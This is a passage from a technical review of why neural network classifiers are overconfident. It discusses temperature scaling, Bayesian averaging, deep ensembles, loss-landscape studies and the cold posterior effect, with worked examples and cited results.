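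Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections. One gave each class its own scaling factor, and the fitted factors were nearly equal. Another replaced the single number with a full matrix. With 100 or more classes, it overfitted the held-out data so badly that it often made calibration worse. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". We would expect this if inflated logits were most of the problem on familiar inputs.

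Tracing overconfidence to the training loss doesn't rule out neglected alternative solutions as a contributing cause, as models simple enough to analyze exactly show.

### Overconfidence with a single minimum

Bai and colleagues' theorem on logistic regression, which is overconfident even with one best fit and plenty of data, comes with a formula for the calibration error. Let $w_\star$ be the true weights, $\hat{w}$ the fitted ones and $\theta$ the angle between them. Among all inputs to which the model gives probability $p$, the true probability averages

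$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the logit that corresponds to $p$, and $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The fitted weights can go wrong by being too long, which inflates the logits, or by pointing in the wrong direction.

An error in the direction of the fitted weights causes overconfidence even when their length is right. In an invented example, let the true weights have length 1 and let $\cos\theta$ be 0.95, where $\theta$ is the angle between the true and fitted weights. If the fitted weights have exactly the right length, predictions of 0.90 come true about 88.6% of the time. If they are also 10% too long, the figure is about 86.6%. The overconfidence due to direction comes from relying too much on one estimate of the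 weights.

But a single temperature also removes almost all of this overconfidence. In the example, $T = 1.18$ brings the model close to calibration at every level. So the success of temperature scaling does not show that the weights were merely too large.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, but Bai and colleagues found the same behaviour with photographs. They fitted a logistic model to 25,000 images, each described by 3,072 numbers, from five CIFAR-10 classes, and it was overconfident. They then drew new labels from the fitted model, so that a logistic model was exactly right for the data, and fitted the model again. It was more overconfident than before, so the overconfidence did not come from using the wrong kind of model.

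Overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable, though. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a specially designed curve and produced a model that was underconfident, but only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. The consistent bias toward overconfidence appears when the number of weights grows along with the data. If the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the remaining error is as likely to be underconfidence as overconfidence.

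### What Bayesian averaging adds

A single best fit still leaves out the solutions that fit almost as well, which a Bayesian average would include. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, tested the effect of including them. They studied a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training adjusts only the second layer, so with a penalty on squared weights the loss has a single minimum however large the network is. This let them calculate the error and calibration of several methods in the limit of large models and datasets, and they checked the results by simulation.

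With almost no penalty, the best fit was always overconfident. Overconfidence was worst when the network had just enough features to classify every training example correctly. At that point, inputs with a predicted probability of 0.75 had true probabilities that averaged 0.5, so the prediction carried no information. Adding features beyond that point improved calibration, which suggests that Guo and colleagues' results on width do not hold in general. Tuning the penalty for the fewest test errors left the model overconfident. Tuning it for the lowest test loss gave better calibration, though some larger networks were slightly underconfident.

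Clarté and colleagues then averaged the predictions from all possible second-layer weights, weighted by posterior probability, with the penalty serving as the prior. When they chose the prior that made the training labels most probable, the average was very close to calibrated, whatever the number of features. Neglecting other plausible weights can therefore cause overconfidence even in a model with only one minimum, and averaging over those weights can correct it. A deep ensemble would not help, because every run on the same features would return the same function.

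However, whether Bayesian averaging corrected the overconfidence depended on the prior. When Clarté and colleagues used the prior that gave the fewest test errors, the Bayesian average was consistently overconfident, and its error rate was almost identical to that of the single best fit with the same penalty. The prior may matter so much because the training data strongly favor larger weights. For example, if 1,000 training examples all have a margin of 2, doubling the logits makes the whole set of labels about $e^{109}$ times more probable. Without a sufficiently strong prior, the smaller weights would then contribute almost nothing to the average.

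Temperature scaling came close to the best Bayesian average without using any alternative solutions, missing perfect calibration by about 0.1 percentage points. This is because averaging in the random-features model adds the same variance to every input's logit, so it lowers confidence in nearly the same way as a single temperature. In a deep network, the variance can differ greatly between inputs, so averaging could make corrections that a single temperature can't. The random-features result is therefore weak evidence about whether a temperature is enough for a network that also learns its first layers.

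MacKay's Laplace approximation did less well. It makes predictions less confident, which helped when the best fit was overconfident but hurt when the best fit was already calibrated.

### Later architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that many large networks trained only once were not seriously overconfident, which suggests that training a single network is not enough to cause the problem. They measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and on altered or newly collected test images. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixers were among the best calibrated. Neither uses the convolutional filters of a ResNet. Both were highly accurate and well calibrated before any temperature scaling, and each prediction came from a single network.

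Network size does not explain the difference. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, in line with the 2017 results. But at equal accuracy, vision transformers had lower calibration error than a family of large ResNets called BiT. The amount of data used for pretraining (training on a large general collection before the task itself) does not explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pretraining did make networks more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated, much as the growth of the logits would suggest.

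Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture itself was responsible, but did not establish how. They also found that whether more accurate BiT networks had better or worse ECE depended on the number of bins used to calculate it. The ranking of model families was more robust, since it was similar under the NLL and the Brier score.

These results weaken any claim that relying on one solution is enough to cause overconfidence. They don't show that the existence of other solutions is harmless, because Minderer and colleagues did not compare runs from different seeds. Predictions may simply vary less between runs for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch.

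Convolutional networks were still overconfident in later measurements. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, fitted temperatures for eight of them on three image datasets, and all eight were above 1. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found the same for six more, with temperatures from 1.02 to 1.80. Among the four CIFAR-100 networks in the 2023 paper, overconfidence varied considerably with design.

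| Network | Test error | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 20 layers | 31.0% | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| ResNet, 56 layers | 27.3% | 1.73 | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| VGG, 19 layers | 26.4% | 2.14 | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 22.5% | 1.07 | 5.3% | 4.6% |

RepVGG, the most accurate of the four, was also the least overconfident before scaling. So better accuracy does not have to come with inflated probabilities, even among convolutional networks.

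### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling barely reduced RepVGG's ECE, which shows a limit of the method. Clarté and colleagues also tried choosing the temperature so that average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data, but RepVGG still had an ECE of 4.4%. When confidence is right on average, most of the remaining error must come from overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others, and no single temperature can correct both. According to their theory, choosing the temperature by NLL works best when a softmax model generated the labels.

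A harder problem arises when a network is not equally likely to be right on inputs that get the same confidence. Suppose a two-class network has confidence 0.95 on 200 images, and is right on 99 of 100 ordinary images and 71 of 100 images of a rare type. Temperature scaling can lower the confidence on all 200 to 0.85, which matches their overall accuracy and gives an ECE of zero. The network is then underconfident by 14 points on the ordinary images and overconfident by the same amount on the rare ones. Equal logits remain equal after division by $T$, so temperature scaling cannot separate the two groups. Several training runs could, if their predictions differ more on the rare type.

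Dabah and Tirer's results suggest this kind of unevenness between classes. They studied conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, here 90%. The sets met that target almost exactly over all images. But for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, one widely used version of the method missed it by an average of 12.6 percentage points in the 5% of classes where it was furthest off. Temperature scaling reduced this gap to 9.0 points. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the gap fell only from 16.0 to 13.8 points. Coverage of label sets is not the same as calibration, but these results show that one correction for all images leaves some classes with coverage far from the target.

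Dataset shift changes the temperature a network needs. Minderer and colleagues found that most of their networks were slightly overconfident on clean photographs and became more so as corruption increased, so a temperature fitted on clean ones was too low for corrupted ones. Calibration worsened more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than in other families, both before and after temperature scaling.

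Training for lower confidence does not solve this. Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Networks trained this way were underconfident on clean images, and some looked better calibrated on corrupted images because the overconfidence caused by corruption offset their underconfidence. The best amount of smoothing depended on how severe the corruption was. After Minderer and colleagues fitted a temperature to each network on clean images, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

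Temperature scaling can also be fitted to the wrong target, because the usual procedure fits $T$ to one label per example, even where people disagree about the answer. In a July 2026 preprint, Dogah used two datasets that record the disagreement. One has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other, ChaosNLI, contains sentence pairs chosen for their ambiguity, each with 100 judgments of whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For three image networks and three language models, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to half of the human label distributions, then compared both on the other half.

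The temperature fitted to human distributions was higher than the ordinary temperature in all nine comparisons, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentences. Using the ordinary temperature instead worsened the Brier score against human judgments by only 0.002 to 0.003 for images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. Both corrections used a single number, so the difference came from the data used to fit it. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any non-decreasing curve, showed the same gap.

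The large gap for sentences probably has more than one cause. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to human distributions also gave a lower ECE against the single majority labels. For the smallest model on one half of ChaosNLI, ECE fell from 24% to 4%. If single labels were the whole problem, the temperature fitted to them should have done well on that measure. Ambiguous sentence pairs probably differ from the ordinary ones used to fit that temperature, which would make part of the gap another case of dataset shift. The models were also right on only 50% to 53% of that half of ChaosNLI. The image results avoid most of these complications, and the gap was tiny for images.

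Training more networks would not add the missing information about human disagreement, because every network learns from the same labels, one per sentence. Averaging their predictions would reduce certainty about an ambiguous sentence only if the networks disagreed about it, and Dogah did not test whether they do.

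## What the loss landscape showed, from 2018

Averaging several networks lowers confidence only where some of them predict different classes. Around 2018, researchers began to study how separately trained networks differ by examining the loss landscape, which is the training loss pictured as terrain. Each point is a setting of the weights, its height is the loss, and training moves downhill from a random starting point. If every training run ended at the same function, averaging five networks would give the same predictions as using one.

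### How chance selects a solution

Training has other sources of randomness besides the starting weights and the order of the examples. Image networks usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. Graphics cards also save time by doing arithmetic in a varying order, which changes the rounding. For each source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 100 times with the other sources held fixed. They then counted how often two of the resulting networks predicted different classes for the same image.

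| What differed between runs | Test images on which two runs disagree | Accuracy gained by averaging two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| Order of examples | 10.6% | 1.81 points |
| Cropping and mirroring | 10.7% | 1.83 points |
| Rounding on the graphics card | 10.5% | 1.76 points |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 1.82 points |

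Each source of chance had about the same effect alone as all of them had together, because any source that alters the weights at all starts a divergence that grows during training. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest step the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, accuracy was 0.18 percentage points apart after one pass through the data and 10.4 points apart after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but pairs like this one disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images.

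A tiny difference in the weights slightly changes the slope of the loss, which changes the next step, and in a deep network these differences grow. They cannot grow in the model with two weights, where gradient descent preserves the difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$, so a change of one ten-billionth at the start is no larger at the end. Summers and Dinneen saw the same stability in linear classifiers, where a one-bit change changed no test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

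The effect of a one-bit change depends on the task. On MNIST, one-bit pairs disagreed on 0.30% of digits, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied. On ImageNet, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. The effect of a small change also depends on the length of training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After short training on CIFAR-10, the altered network disagreed with the original on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 passes through the data, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%.

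The early part of training does not determine the outcome either. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the randomness differ between them. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start.

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness in training matters most. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that the starting weights had more influence than the order of examples, although order mattered more at higher learning rates. Jordan cites one later study with the same result and another with the opposite result. Learning rates may account for some of the conflict. In the experiments by Apicella and colleagues, starting weights dominated on three tabular datasets, where the learning rate was 0.001, but much less clearly on images, where it was 0.1. The networks and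 data also differed between those experiments, so this explanation is only a guess.

For uncertainty, the arbitrariness of the choice between networks matters more than the ranking of the sources. The training data give no reason to prefer the network from one run over the one that would have resulted from flipping a bit in its starting weights. Averaging networks that started one bit apart also improved results as much as averaging networks with unrelated starting weights.

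### Low-loss paths between solutions

In 2018, two groups found that a curved path of low loss joins two trained networks, even though the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. This finding, known as mode connectivity, appeared in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018). Fort and colleagues note that such a path existed for every pair anyone had tried. This complicates the obvious picture of the solutions as many separate valleys.

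To find a path, one can bend the line. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, give the formula for a common choice, the quadratic Bezier curve. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two trained networks, the curve is

$$\theta(r) = (1-r)^2\,\theta_1 + 2r(1-r)\,\theta_c + r^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

The control point $\theta_c$ is a third set of weights that pulls the curve to one side. Training keeps the two ends fixed and adjusts only $\theta_c$. Each step picks a random position $r$ along the curve, measures the loss of the network there, and moves $\theta_c$ to lower that loss.

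For example, suppose the model that predicts $abx$ is trained on data where the correct output is $2x$, and two runs end at $(a, b) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, at $(1.5, 1.5)$, the model predicts $2.25x$ instead of $2x$. A Bezier curve between the same points, with its control point at $(1.33, 1.33)$, keeps the product $ab$ within 0.003 of 2 the whole way.

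Every point on that curve computes nearly the same function, but low loss along a path does not guarantee this. In the two-weight model, the straight line from (1, 1) to (2.5, −0.5) has zero loss throughout because the weights always sum to 2, yet the prediction at the input (1, −1) rises steadily from 0 to 3.

In real networks, the function changes along a low-loss path. Fort and colleagues built such a path between two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along it, but the predictions shifted from those of one network towards those of the other. Yun and colleagues found that networks at the midpoints of different paths gave noticeably different outputs. They also improved an ensemble of two ImageNet networks by adding the network at the midpoint of the path between them, but adding more networks from the same path helped little.

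Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the paths to multi-dimensional regions that connect many trained networks. They report that ensembles drawn from these regions are more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to dataset shift than ensembles of independently trained networks. They also report that, starting from one trained network, finding a region takes only a few extra passes through the training data. If so, an ensemble can get useful variety without separate valleys or several complete training runs.

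### Reordering the hidden units

One reason the straight line crosses high loss is that the two networks may have their hidden units in different orders. Take a network with two hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted input if positive and zero otherwise. The first unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1, so together they compute $f(x) = x$. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the original weights and the swapped ones every weight is zero, so the network there outputs 0 for every input.

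Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in the order of units explain the barriers between separately trained networks. If the units of one network are first reordered to match the other, the loss along the straight line between them should usually stay low. *Git Re-Basin*, a 2022 paper by Ainsworth and colleagues, introduced algorithms that search for a matching order. After this reordering, the straight line between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 no longer crossed a barrier. The method worked best for very wide networks, and the paper gives a counterexample to the claim that reordering always brings solutions into one valley.

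Aligning two networks by reordering their hidden units doesn't change either network's output, so two runs that disagree on 10.7% of test images still disagree on exactly those images afterward. The alignment results show that solutions lie closer together in weight space than they seemed to, which makes them easier to merge, but alignment doesn't reduce the number of distinct functions.

### Comparing functions directly

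Earlier landscape studies mostly tracked loss and accuracy, but Fort and colleagues measured how much the learned functions differed. They wanted to know why deep ensembles outperformed Bayesian methods that should, in theory, be better. They hypothesized that separate training runs reach different modes, while the usual Bayesian approximations explore only one.

They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: a small one with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71%, and a 20-layer ResNet with 90%. They repeated some experiments with the same ResNet on CIFAR-100 and with a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

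One comparison used the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Networks trained from different starting weights had similarities close to 0, while snapshots of one network during a single run were much more alike. But the similarity of weights is weak evidence about whether networks compute the same function. In the example with two hidden units, the original and swapped weights compute the same function even though their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible.

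Label disagreement, the share of test images that two networks classify differently, was the more informative comparison. Snapshots from the same run mostly agreed, while networks from separate runs disagreed much more. When Fort and colleagues projected the predictions into two dimensions, each run formed its own cluster.

They then sampled new networks around a single trained one in four ways:

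- **Random directions:** they moved the weights by various distances along randomly chosen directions.
- **Dropout:** they switched off random units, at several different rates.
- **Diagonal Gaussian:** they recorded the mean and spread of each weight late in training, then drew every weight independently.
- **Low-rank Gaussian:** they drew weights along the main directions in which the weights had moved together late in training.

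These represent the Bayesian shortcuts that describe the area around one solution. To compare them with separate training runs, Fort and colleagues had to account for accuracy, because a network that guesses at random will often disagree with any other. For each network, they divided its rate of disagreement with a reference network by its error rate, then plotted the result against its accuracy in what they call the diversity–accuracy plane.

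They also calculated two limits for it. Suppose the reference network is 90% accurate on ten classes and another network is 85% accurate. If the two make unrelated errors, and wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong classes, they disagree on this share of images:

$$0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.15 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 0.233$$

The terms cover images that only the second network gets right, images that only the reference gets right, and images that both get wrong in different ways. Dividing by the error rate of 0.15 gives a diversity of 1.56. At the other limit, the second network is the reference with some labels flipped at random. Flipping 5.6% of them lowers accuracy to 85% and gives a diversity of only 0.38.

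Networks sampled from around one solution became more diverse only by losing accuracy. Separately trained networks were both diverse and accurate, and none of the four sampling methods matched them. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with stronger networks, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the two weak CIFAR-10 networks. Fort and colleagues also tested a sampler designed to visit several solutions in one long run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. It did well, but its networks were less diverse than separately trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

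Even separate runs were less diverse than networks with unrelated errors would be. Summers and Dinneen's ResNets were wrong on about 10% of images, and pairs disagreed on 10.7%, which gives a diversity of about 1.07. Two unrelated networks of that accuracy would have a diversity of 1.89. For pairs to disagree so little, both networks must be wrong on at least 4.6% of the images, nearly half of each one's errors. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%. Averaging cannot correct a mistake when the runs all give the same wrong answer.

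### Ensembles and shifted images

To see whether the extra diversity was useful, Fort and colleagues compared four predictors built from the medium CIFAR-10 network: a single run, an average of samples around that run, an ensemble of separate runs, and an ensemble with samples around each member. Sampling and ensembling each improved results. Ensembling helped more than sampling, and combining them helped more than either did alone. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, but sampling helped less when the individual networks had reached better solutions.

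They repeated the comparison on corrupted versions of both datasets and also measured the conflict between the predicted probabilities of five networks, using the entropy-based measure described earlier, up to a constant factor. Conflict was greatest between separate runs, and their lead over the sampling methods grew under corruption. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given images of house numbers, the measure was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian.

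Fort and colleagues reason that averaging similar functions cannot reduce overconfidence, and that greater diversity explains why ensembles did best under dataset shift in the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. The first claim is sound, because the average of nearly identical functions is close to each of them. The second is plausible but less certain, because Fort and colleagues measured accuracy and the Brier score on corrupted images, not ECE. More diverse methods also scored better, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from reduced overconfidence.

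Equally good solutions can also differ in how well they recognize unfamiliar inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ImageNet from different seeds and tested several detection methods on them. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted. For RankFeat, which uses a network's internal features, that share ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% across five runs.

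That spread is less relevant to overconfidence than it looks. Five DenseNet-121 runs, with ImageNet accuracies between 74.2% and 74.5%, wrongly accepted between 55.7% and 61.0% of images from a collection of plants and animals as familiar when the detector used only the network's confidence. So every run was confident about more than half of the unfamiliar images, and choosing a different run made little difference to the rate. An ensemble would still help if the runs were confident about different images or in different classes, but these rates don't show whether they were.

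### Counting the predictions in dispute

Researchers who study Rashomon sets measure the same multiplicity with different statistics. Pairwise disagreement, which Summers and Dinneen used, is the share of inputs on which two models differ, averaged over pairs. Ambiguity, which Marx and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set differ. They also defined discrepancy, the largest number of predictions that could change if one competing model replaced another.

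Ambiguity can be far higher than pairwise disagreement. Suppose 100 networks classify 10,000 images, and each departs from the common answer on a separate set of 100 images. Any two networks disagree on only 2% of images, but every image has one network that departs from the common answer, so ambiguity is 100%. Adding models to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so the figure depends on the number of models trained.

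Apicella and colleagues found that ambiguity reached about 50% among ResNets on CIFAR-10, in pools of up to 100 networks with similar accuracy. It was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler set of clothing pictures. Adding less accurate networks soon stopped raising ambiguity, so a fairly small group of good networks already accounted for most of the disagreement. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of inputs on several datasets but was more widespread on the image datasets.

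Apicella and colleagues also estimated which input features each prediction depended on. Even when two networks predicted the same class, the most important features often differed, especially when the networks were trained on tabular data from different starting weights. These estimates do not prove that the networks work differently inside. If the networks do work differently, two that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on inputs where those features indicate different classes.

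Ambiguity and pairwise disagreement, as defined here, compare predicted labels and ignore confidence. Two networks that put the probability that an image shows a cat at 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing, while two that put it at 0.99 and 0.60 count as agreeing. Overconfidence depends on these probabilities, and high ambiguity could come entirely from images that every network was unsure about.

Reducing disagreement between models also does not necessarily fix their calibration. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes a procedure that repeatedly finds the two models that disagree most, identifies which one does worse on held-out labels where they differ, and corrects its predictions. This often brought disagreement close to zero with competitive accuracy. But the procedure could not directly correct miscalibration that the models shared, because it relies on finding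 disagreement. Correcting shared miscalibration required another step that compared each model's predictions with the labels of nearby examples. The experiments used a mixture of learning algorithms on two-class problems, but the same reasoning applies to runs of one network.

### What disagreement leaves open about confidence

Together, the landscape studies show that the solutions a single training run leaves out are different functions. The share of inputs on which they disagree ranges from under 1% for digits to a fifth for ImageNet photographs. They still disagree when low-loss paths connect them or when their units are reordered.

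Temperature scaling removed most of a ResNet's overconfidence on CIFAR-100 without changing any of its predicted classes. If someone trained 100 such networks and scaled each one, their label disagreement, ambiguity and positions on the diversity–accuracy plane would stay the same. The same amount of label disagreement can therefore occur with severe overconfidence or almost none, so disagreement among solutions does not show that leaving some of them out causes overconfidence.

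## The 2020 claim and its test by Bayesian averaging

Solutions can disagree even when calibration is good, so blaming their disagreement for overconfidence requires a further argument. Wilson and Izmailov based theirs on probability theory and concluded, "The fundamental reason for miscalibration is ignoring epistemic uncertainty." Shortly before, Wilson (2019) had called this only "a key reason" in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. The stronger claim can be tested because Bayesian averaging includes the ignored uncertainty. If it is right, computing the average more exactly should improve calibration.

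### The argument

A modern network has so many weights that the training data don't strongly favour one setting of them over the rest. The posterior therefore spreads over a large region of settings that compute different functions. Ordinary training keeps only one of these functions. Confidence should be lower where the others disagree with it, but a single network's confidence doesn't reflect that disagreement.

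Wilson and Izmailov accept that averaging would change little if the posterior had one sharp peak and predictions barely varied across it. Enough data would produce both conditions. A Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and mixes several only because there isn't yet enough data to identify it. As data accumulate, the posterior collapses onto one hypothesis, so overconfidence from this source should fade. But if the truth is a combination of several functions, the collapse does harm, and more data can make the average worse.

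The Bayesian average includes some weight settings that fit the training data but predict badly on new data. The defence is that good solutions tend to lie in wide, flat regions of low loss, and a region's contribution to the average depends on its volume as well as its posterior density. A region twice as wide in each of 100 directions has about $10^{30}$ times the volume, so it can dominate the average even if a narrow region of bad solutions fits slightly better.

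This shows that ignoring disagreement can cause overconfidence, but not how much of the observed overconfidence it causes. Wilson and Izmailov point to the overconfident networks of Guo and colleagues as what needs explaining, but growing logits also explain that overconfidence, and the 2020 paper doesn't separate the two causes. The word "fundamental" also implies that a correct average would leave no miscalibration, which is true only under a certain condition.

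### What exact averaging guarantees

If the true weights are drawn at random from the prior, and a network with those weights generates both the training labels and a test label, the Bayesian average is the exact probability of each possible test label given the data. Over many problems generated this way, labels given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. This match between probability and accuracy is guaranteed over the whole collection of problems, not for each one, and only if the prior and the likelihood match how the problems arise.

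For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, averaging with a prior that treats every bias as equally likely gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads. This is correct if the mint makes coins of every bias equally often, because among its coins that land heads 7 times in 10, the next toss is heads 67% of the time. If the mint makes only fair coins, the correct figure is 50% and the prediction is overconfident. If half its coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, a coin that gave seven heads is almost certainly of the first kind, so the correct figure is 90% and the prediction is underconfident. In the last two cases, the calculation is exact and takes full account of uncertainty about the bias, and the prediction is wrong only because the prior doesn't match the coins the mint makes.

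So even in principle, miscalibration can have causes other than ignoring epistemic uncertainty. Nobody knows what distribution image-labelling problems come from, and researchers mostly use Gaussian priors over weights because they are convenient. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, note that Bayesian inference is optimal in one theory that measures error as an average over networks drawn from the same Gaussian family as the prior. Wilson concedes that the prior and the likelihood will be imperfect, but argues that an imperfect average is still better than none. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, repeats the claim that a single estimate discards epistemic uncertainty, but says the calibration benefits of Bayesian methods depend on a well-specified model.

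### Ensembles as approximate averages

In 2020 many researchers saw deep ensembles as a rival to Bayesian methods that had beaten them in benchmarks like the one by Ovadia and colleagues. Wilson and Izmailov argued that ensembles won because they were the better Bayesian approximation. An ensemble divides the posterior probability equally among several modes instead of putting it all on one weight setting. Estimating the average prediction requires weight settings whose predictions differ, but they needn't be faithful samples from the posterior. The predictions of five networks from separate modes may differ more than those of a thousand samples from around one mode.

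Wilson and Izmailov checked this on a regression problem small enough that they could compute a nearly exact answer. The network had three hidden layers of ten units, and the 120 training points lay in clusters with gaps between them. To get the nearly exact answer, they ran 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the rolling-ball sampler Neal introduced to the field. They started each chain from a trained network. They then compared the result with an ensemble of 50 networks and with a variational Gaussian around one solution.

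In the gaps between clusters, the ensemble's uncertainty looked much like the reference, while the variational method was far too confident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly reduced its Wasserstein distance from the reference, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Drawing more samples from the variational Gaussian barely changed its distance from the reference.

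But the reference depends on the assumptions used in the averaging, and these did not match how the data were generated. The data came from a network whose weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the outputs. The calculation assumed standard deviations of 10 for the weights and 0.02 for the noise. With the noise set that low, an interval that should contain 95% of new observations would contain only about 30% where the data determine the function closely. The experiment is good evidence that ensembles can approximate a Bayesian average, but it doesn't test whether that average is calibrated.

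Even if most of the benefit comes from separate modes, the spread within each mode might add something. Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWAG to capture both the separate modes and the spread within them. It builds on SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), which keeps training a trained network at a constant learning rate, records the weights after each pass through the data, and fits a Gaussian to their mean and spread. MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian to each of several independent runs, draws networks from all the Gaussians, and averages the predictions.

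They repeated the CIFAR-10 corruption benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues with a 20-layer ResNet, giving each method ten training runs. MultiSWAG drew 20 networks from each run, so it averaged 200 predictions per image, while the plain ensemble averaged ten. Under heavy corruption, MultiSWAG had lower NLL and ECE than the ensemble. On lightly corrupted images, it helped mainly when only a few runs were available.

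MultiSWA, a variant that needs less compute, keeps only one network per run, the mean of each Gaussian. It represents no uncertainty within a mode, yet it also had lower NLL than the plain ensemble when both used the same compute for prediction. Part of MultiSWAG's advantage therefore probably comes from better networks at the centres of the Gaussians, not from representing more of the uncertainty.

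Wilson and Izmailov also trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the labels shuffled. The test error of single networks fell, rose and then fell again as width increased. SWAG around one solution reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG eliminated it, for NLL as well as error. This is consistent with later calculations by Clarté and colleagues for random features, where a Bayesian average with a suitable prior stayed calibrated at any width. In the ResNets, though, accuracy improved along with NLL, so the result alone is weak evidence about calibration.

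### Cold posteriors

While this work was under way, Wenzel and colleagues published a result that seemed to point the other way, in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They studied posteriors made artificially sharper or wider than Bayes' rule prescribes. In the notation of Wilson and Izmailov, such a posterior is

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w)$$

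The number $T$, called a temperature, controls how widely the weights vary across the networks in the average, and values below 1 narrow that spread. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, it doesn't change the logits of any given network. At $T = 0.1$ the calculation counts every training example ten times. For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses and a flat prior, the ordinary posterior for the chance of heads has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. At $T = 0.1$ they become 0.70 and 0.05. As $T$ approaches zero, only the best fit of 0.7 remains.

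Wenzel and colleagues sampled posteriors for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a text network that classified film reviews. At temperature $T = 1$, which gives the posterior defined by Bayes' rule, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. They were better than the single network's when $T$ was well below 1, a result that became known as the cold posterior effect.

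This result counts against the 2020 claim, because restoring all of the supposedly missing uncertainty made predictions worse. It doesn't refute the claim, because the sharpened average beat the single network, so a smaller amount of averaging than the theory called for did help.

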